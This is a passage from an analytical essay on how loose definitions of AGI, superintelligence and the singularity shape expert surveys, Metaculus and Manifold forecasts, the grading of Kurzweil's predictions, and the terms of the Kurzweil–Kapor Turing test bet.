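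Loose words can also help people cooperate. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the early years of a zoology museum at Berkeley in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989). Scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university officials all worked with the same specimens and maps, but for different purposes. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects". Each group could adapt them to its own needs, yet they stayed recognizable enough for everyone to work together.

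AI researchers, a cofounder of Apple and Richard Branson could all sign the 2025 appeal for a prohibition on superintelligence without first agreeing on a test for it. The word's vagueness became a problem once Sanders and Casar had to turn the idea into a criminal law. If this explanation is right, people will tolerate a vague word while they are building a coalition and start to fight over its meaning when somebody has to enforce a law that uses it.

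Vague terms can also benefit the people who use them. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of writing about AI's future, Grba (2025) argues that the vagueness of "AGI", "superintelligence" and "the singularity" leaves room for unfounded claims, which the AI industry and friendly institutes then spread. Grba doesn't measure how often this happens. He also describes the singularity as a benevolent merger of people and machines, which leaves out Vinge's fear that it could end the human era.

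Aguilera Briones argues that whoever chooses the working definition of AGI also decides when a company may announce that AGI has arrived, and that the announcement can raise the company's value or bring regulation closer. To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones used six approaches to defining AGI to check the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks.

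| Approach | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of capability | No |
| Psychological tests of separate mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Ability to replace workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Rejecting the term as unhelpful | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and calls for others to repeat it. Newer models might change some answers. The exercise still shows why a company would prefer one definition to another, but it cannot show that any company chose its definition for that reason.

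Commercial advantage is not the whole explanation, because companies do not always prefer loose words. Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits when their contract depended on the term. Sales also cannot explain why Vinge used "singularity" for at least four different events in 1993, long before any company was promising superintelligence.

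## How far definitions change forecasts and their grading

Surveys of AI researchers directly measure how far wording can move a forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 who had recently published in one of six leading venues. Two of the questions seem to describe nearly the same event, the point at which machines outdo people at everything. The researchers' answers gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2047 on one question and by 2116 on the other.

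### Every task or every occupation

The question with the earlier date was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which exists once machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury duty, where being human is itself an advantage.

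The survey received 1,714 answers to the question about tasks and 774 to the one about occupations. Each respondent gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates above are the years when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents in the 2023 round put it 69 years later. Earlier rounds also put full automation far in the future. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first round, reports a forecast of 122 years for full automation. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that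 included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, about a fifth of the 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans. The question about occupations also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about these hard cases may have led people to give later dates. Respondents may also have associated occupations with physical work, or ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace people.

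The explanation about physical work fits poorly with the jobs that respondents expected to last longest. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). A future survey could test some of the other explanations by giving both questions the same introduction.

Forecasts also depend on the form in which people are asked to give them. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, while the others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The researchers combined the two sets of answers with equal weight because they could not tell which was more accurate.

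A small change in a threshold can have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave even odds that AI could do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99 percent of them within 50 years.

Summaries often lose these differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organization RAND. One chapter describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is wording from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, and then reports the 69-year gap. Under that definition the gap would be no surprise, because typical performance in most professions is much easier than superior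 performance in all of them. The review's summary gives the right definition, but adds that full automation requires economic deployment. Respondents to the survey that found the gap had been told to disregard deployment.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks different questions. In one, experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, was the closest match to what had happened. The average answer was 23 percent, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could also have answered 23 percent, if they expected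 that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The institute changed its report after a reader objected.

### Three questions on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms usually define events in more detail than surveys do, and their users can update their forecasts at any time. On Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a system that can do four unlike things without excessive training data. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists them:

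- pass a Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human
- score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- do well on the Winograd Challenge, a test of language comprehension
- play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*

In 2021 people called such a system the "first AGI". The question now calls it only "weakly general".

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets a longer list of requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to expose it. It needs robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions. It must also average 90 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of the programming problems in the APPS set on the first attempt.

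The third question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), is about the delay between weakly general AI and superintelligence. The table gives the median forecasts on three occasions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Delay from weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Not available |
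| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 32.8 months |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 months |

By early December 2026, Metaculus forecast general AI for April 15, 2030, more than three years earlier than it had in October 2025. New evidence presumably explains most of that shift, since the definition had not become easier to meet. The forecast for weakly general AI has moved less predictably. Its median was 2036 in February 2021 and 2026 four years later, but then moved to 2027 even as AI advanced quickly. Systems that solve famous mathematical problems would have no trouble with the SAT requirement, so the remaining doubt must concern the other requirements or how judges will apply them.

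Adding up the 2026 figures puts superintelligence in January 2030, 28 months after weakly general AI and ten months before general AI. The October 2025 figures put it almost three years before general AI. Medians don't strictly add, especially when some of the possible delays are very long, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But this odd order could still be right, because a program might surpass everyone at intellectual work and fail the robotics requirement for general AI.

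Other forecasts on Metaculus suggest that whether the singularity is near depends heavily on what the word means. Forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, far below the 20 or 30 percent that economists use as thresholds. They gave only a 4.5 percent chance that anyone would have uploaded a human mind by then. The people who expected superintelligence in the early 2030s therefore mostly did not expect an economic singularity or uploads soon afterwards. The growth and upload forecasts came from 35 and 85 people respectively, so they are rough.

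Even a detailed checklist can be hard to apply. *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 post that compares such questions, notes that nobody had tested most of the best models on either MMLU or APPS. A model could have met those two requirements without anyone knowing. Developers tend to move on to harder benchmarks, but the question still requires the old ones.

People also disagree about whether a system that met the whole list would be AGI. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny market on the prediction site Manifold, traders gave a 76 percent chance that the general AI question is too weak. The market's creator decides the outcome, based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that meets the list AGI.

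### Disagreement that definitions don't explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about dates. They distinguish three stages that people often treat as one: a system with some ability first exists, companies use it widely, and it measurably changes society. So a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be right.

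Questions with checkable criteria do not always get earlier forecasts than loosely worded ones. *Forecasting AGI* also argues that such questions have to cover a narrower, easier target, and that this is why platforms produce earlier dates than surveys. But when the paper appeared, Manifold's loosely worded question, about a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can, had a 47 percent chance of resolving before 2028. Metaculus, which used a precise list of criteria, put even odds in the middle of 2030. Its list was harder in one respect, because it included robotics.

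Forecasts can differ even when they use the same definition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria exactly, but its expected date in April 2026 was 2036, while the Metaculus date was about 2033 earlier in the year. Part of this gap arises because Manifold reports a mean and Metaculus a median, and a small chance of a very late date raises a mean much more than a median. The rest is presumably because the two sites had different forecasters, with only about two dozen on Manifold.

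A clearer case comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. This is about as well defined as a question about AI can be, yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve such problems. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after three years. The people who expected a long wait were wrong about the technology, so better wording would not have helped them.

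According to the RAND review, three questions of fact remain even when everyone uses the same definition: whether larger versions of today's models will be enough or AGI needs a new approach, how quickly a capable system will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it can do most AI research. People in the same organization who look at the same data give different answers to these questions.

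Short-term results have not settled these questions either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on questions about 2025. Some people in the two groups agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what will follow.

### Grading Kurzweil and others

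Loose wording also causes problems when somebody grades an old forecast. In October 2010, Ray Kurzweil published a report on 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and counted the first two groups as correct for a score of 86 percent. In 2012, Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed a shorter list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found them mostly inaccurate.

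Volunteers on the forum LessWrong rated just over 100 of the book's predictions for 2019 as "true", "weakly true", "weakly false", "false" or "impossible to decide". About two-thirds of the ratings were "false" or "weakly false". This result can't be compared directly with the score Kurzweil gave himself, because predicting twenty years ahead is harder than predicting ten. The volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous, but they had to guess what he had meant.

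Some verdicts depend on a single word. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated speech and commonly wear computers in clothing and jewelry. Translation software for phones and wearable sensors both existed by about then, but as with Moravec's household robots, the existence of the technology doesn't settle whether the forecast came true. An assessor would mark both predictions true if "commonly" means that anyone could buy these products, and false if it means that most people had them.

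The total also depends on how an assessor divides the text into predictions. If a sentence predicts three devices and two of them appear, an assessor could count two successes out of three, one partial success or one failure. Two assessors who agree about every device could therefore give the same book quite different scores.

Recent forecasts raise the same difficulties. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an unsigned website, had graded five well-known predictions by early September and judged only one correct. That prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it judged to have failed include the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. Companies did use programming agents that year, so the verdict depends on whether joining the workforce means being used at work or holding a job.

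Another failed prediction is labelled "Radiologists obsolete". In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. He could have meant better at reading scans, which is one task among many, or better at the whole job. The label reflects the second, stronger meaning. Five predictions picked for being attention-grabbing are also weak evidence about forecasters in general.

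### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil made one of his predictions in a form that is much easier to grade. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet through its Long Bets project. Wired reported at the time that the project would keep each bet's terms public so that nobody could quietly forget a failed prediction.

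*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging typed messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

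Judges may call all four candidates human, so a machine could meet the first condition even if every judge ranked it last. The second condition prevents a machine ranked that low from winning.

The rules also allow candidates to invent their life stories. The computer may not contain biological neurons, but it may contain artificial emulations of them, so an upload could win the bet for Kurzweil.

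The rules leave other matters to a committee of three: Kurzweil or his representative, Kapor or his, and a third person whom the first two choose. The committee picks the judges and the human candidates "using its best judgment", and the rules don't specify how skilled the judges must be at exposing machines. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. That number could matter even for a perfect imitation. If judges could only rank the candidates at random, the computer would meet the second condition in more than half of the trials, but it could easily fail one of three.

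One precise clause requires the judges and human candidates to be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, even through "the use of an external computer". Read strictly, this could now rule out anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, and by 2029 the committee may struggle to find suitable people who don't.

The rules have already kept one false claim from counting. In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33 percent of the judges in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil, who could have tried to claim victory, instead posted a transcript to show the program's weaknesses. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

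The bet stays open until the end of 2029 unless a computer passes first. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60 percent chance. That October, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* gave him 85 percent. The median forecast on a related Metaculus question, about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030. Different people answered the two questions, which could explain the gap, but forecasters may also have expected the bet's judges to be easier to fool.

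A very capable machine could also lose, for example by refusing to pretend to be human or by answering so well that the judges recognized it. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* argues that this bias against the machine is deliberate, because it removes all doubt if a machine does pass. The bias is a good reason to take a pass seriously, but it would also make a victory for Kapor weak evidence that computers lacked human-level intelligence.

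### Precise criteria that miss the point

The chatbot Goostman exceeded the organizers' threshold of convincing 30 percent of the judges that it was human. It did so by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so that judges excused its odd English and its ignorance. It therefore met the criterion without showing the intelligence that the test was meant to detect.

An announcement alone can also satisfy a forecast's criterion. In early 2025, according to *Forecasting AGI*, traders on two markets put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 24 and 27 percent, while traders on Manifold put the chance of AGI arriving from any developer at only 14 percent. An announcement is easy to verify, but traders evidently thought OpenAI could make one without having built AGI.

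The opposite mistake is to define exactly what people care about, but in terms nobody can observe. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition captures economic importance well, but no company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to guess what it would do.

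Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose three tests for a definition of advanced AI. The goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and progress towards the goal must be measurable. They argue that the usual definitions of AGI each fail at least one test, and recommend replacing AGI with an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything "important" that humans do. They would measure how quickly it learns new tasks. That is a sensible measure, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, so their own definition is hard to square with the third test.

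Sarma and colleagues answer the objection by recommending several imperfect measures instead of a single definitive one. They suggest tracking the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Each can mislead, because developers can train for a benchmark, for example, and programmers in one experiment believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. But leaked questions and wishful thinking are separate sources of error, so agreement between benchmark scores and researchers' accounts is better evidence than either alone. Agreement among three public benchmarks would not have this advantage if all their questions had leaked into the training data, since the same error would affect all three.

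Forecasters could likewise split the Metaculus question on general AI into separate questions about conversation, programming, academic knowledge and robotics. Readers interested in factories could then start with the robotics question, about assembling a model car, which those interested in office jobs could ignore.
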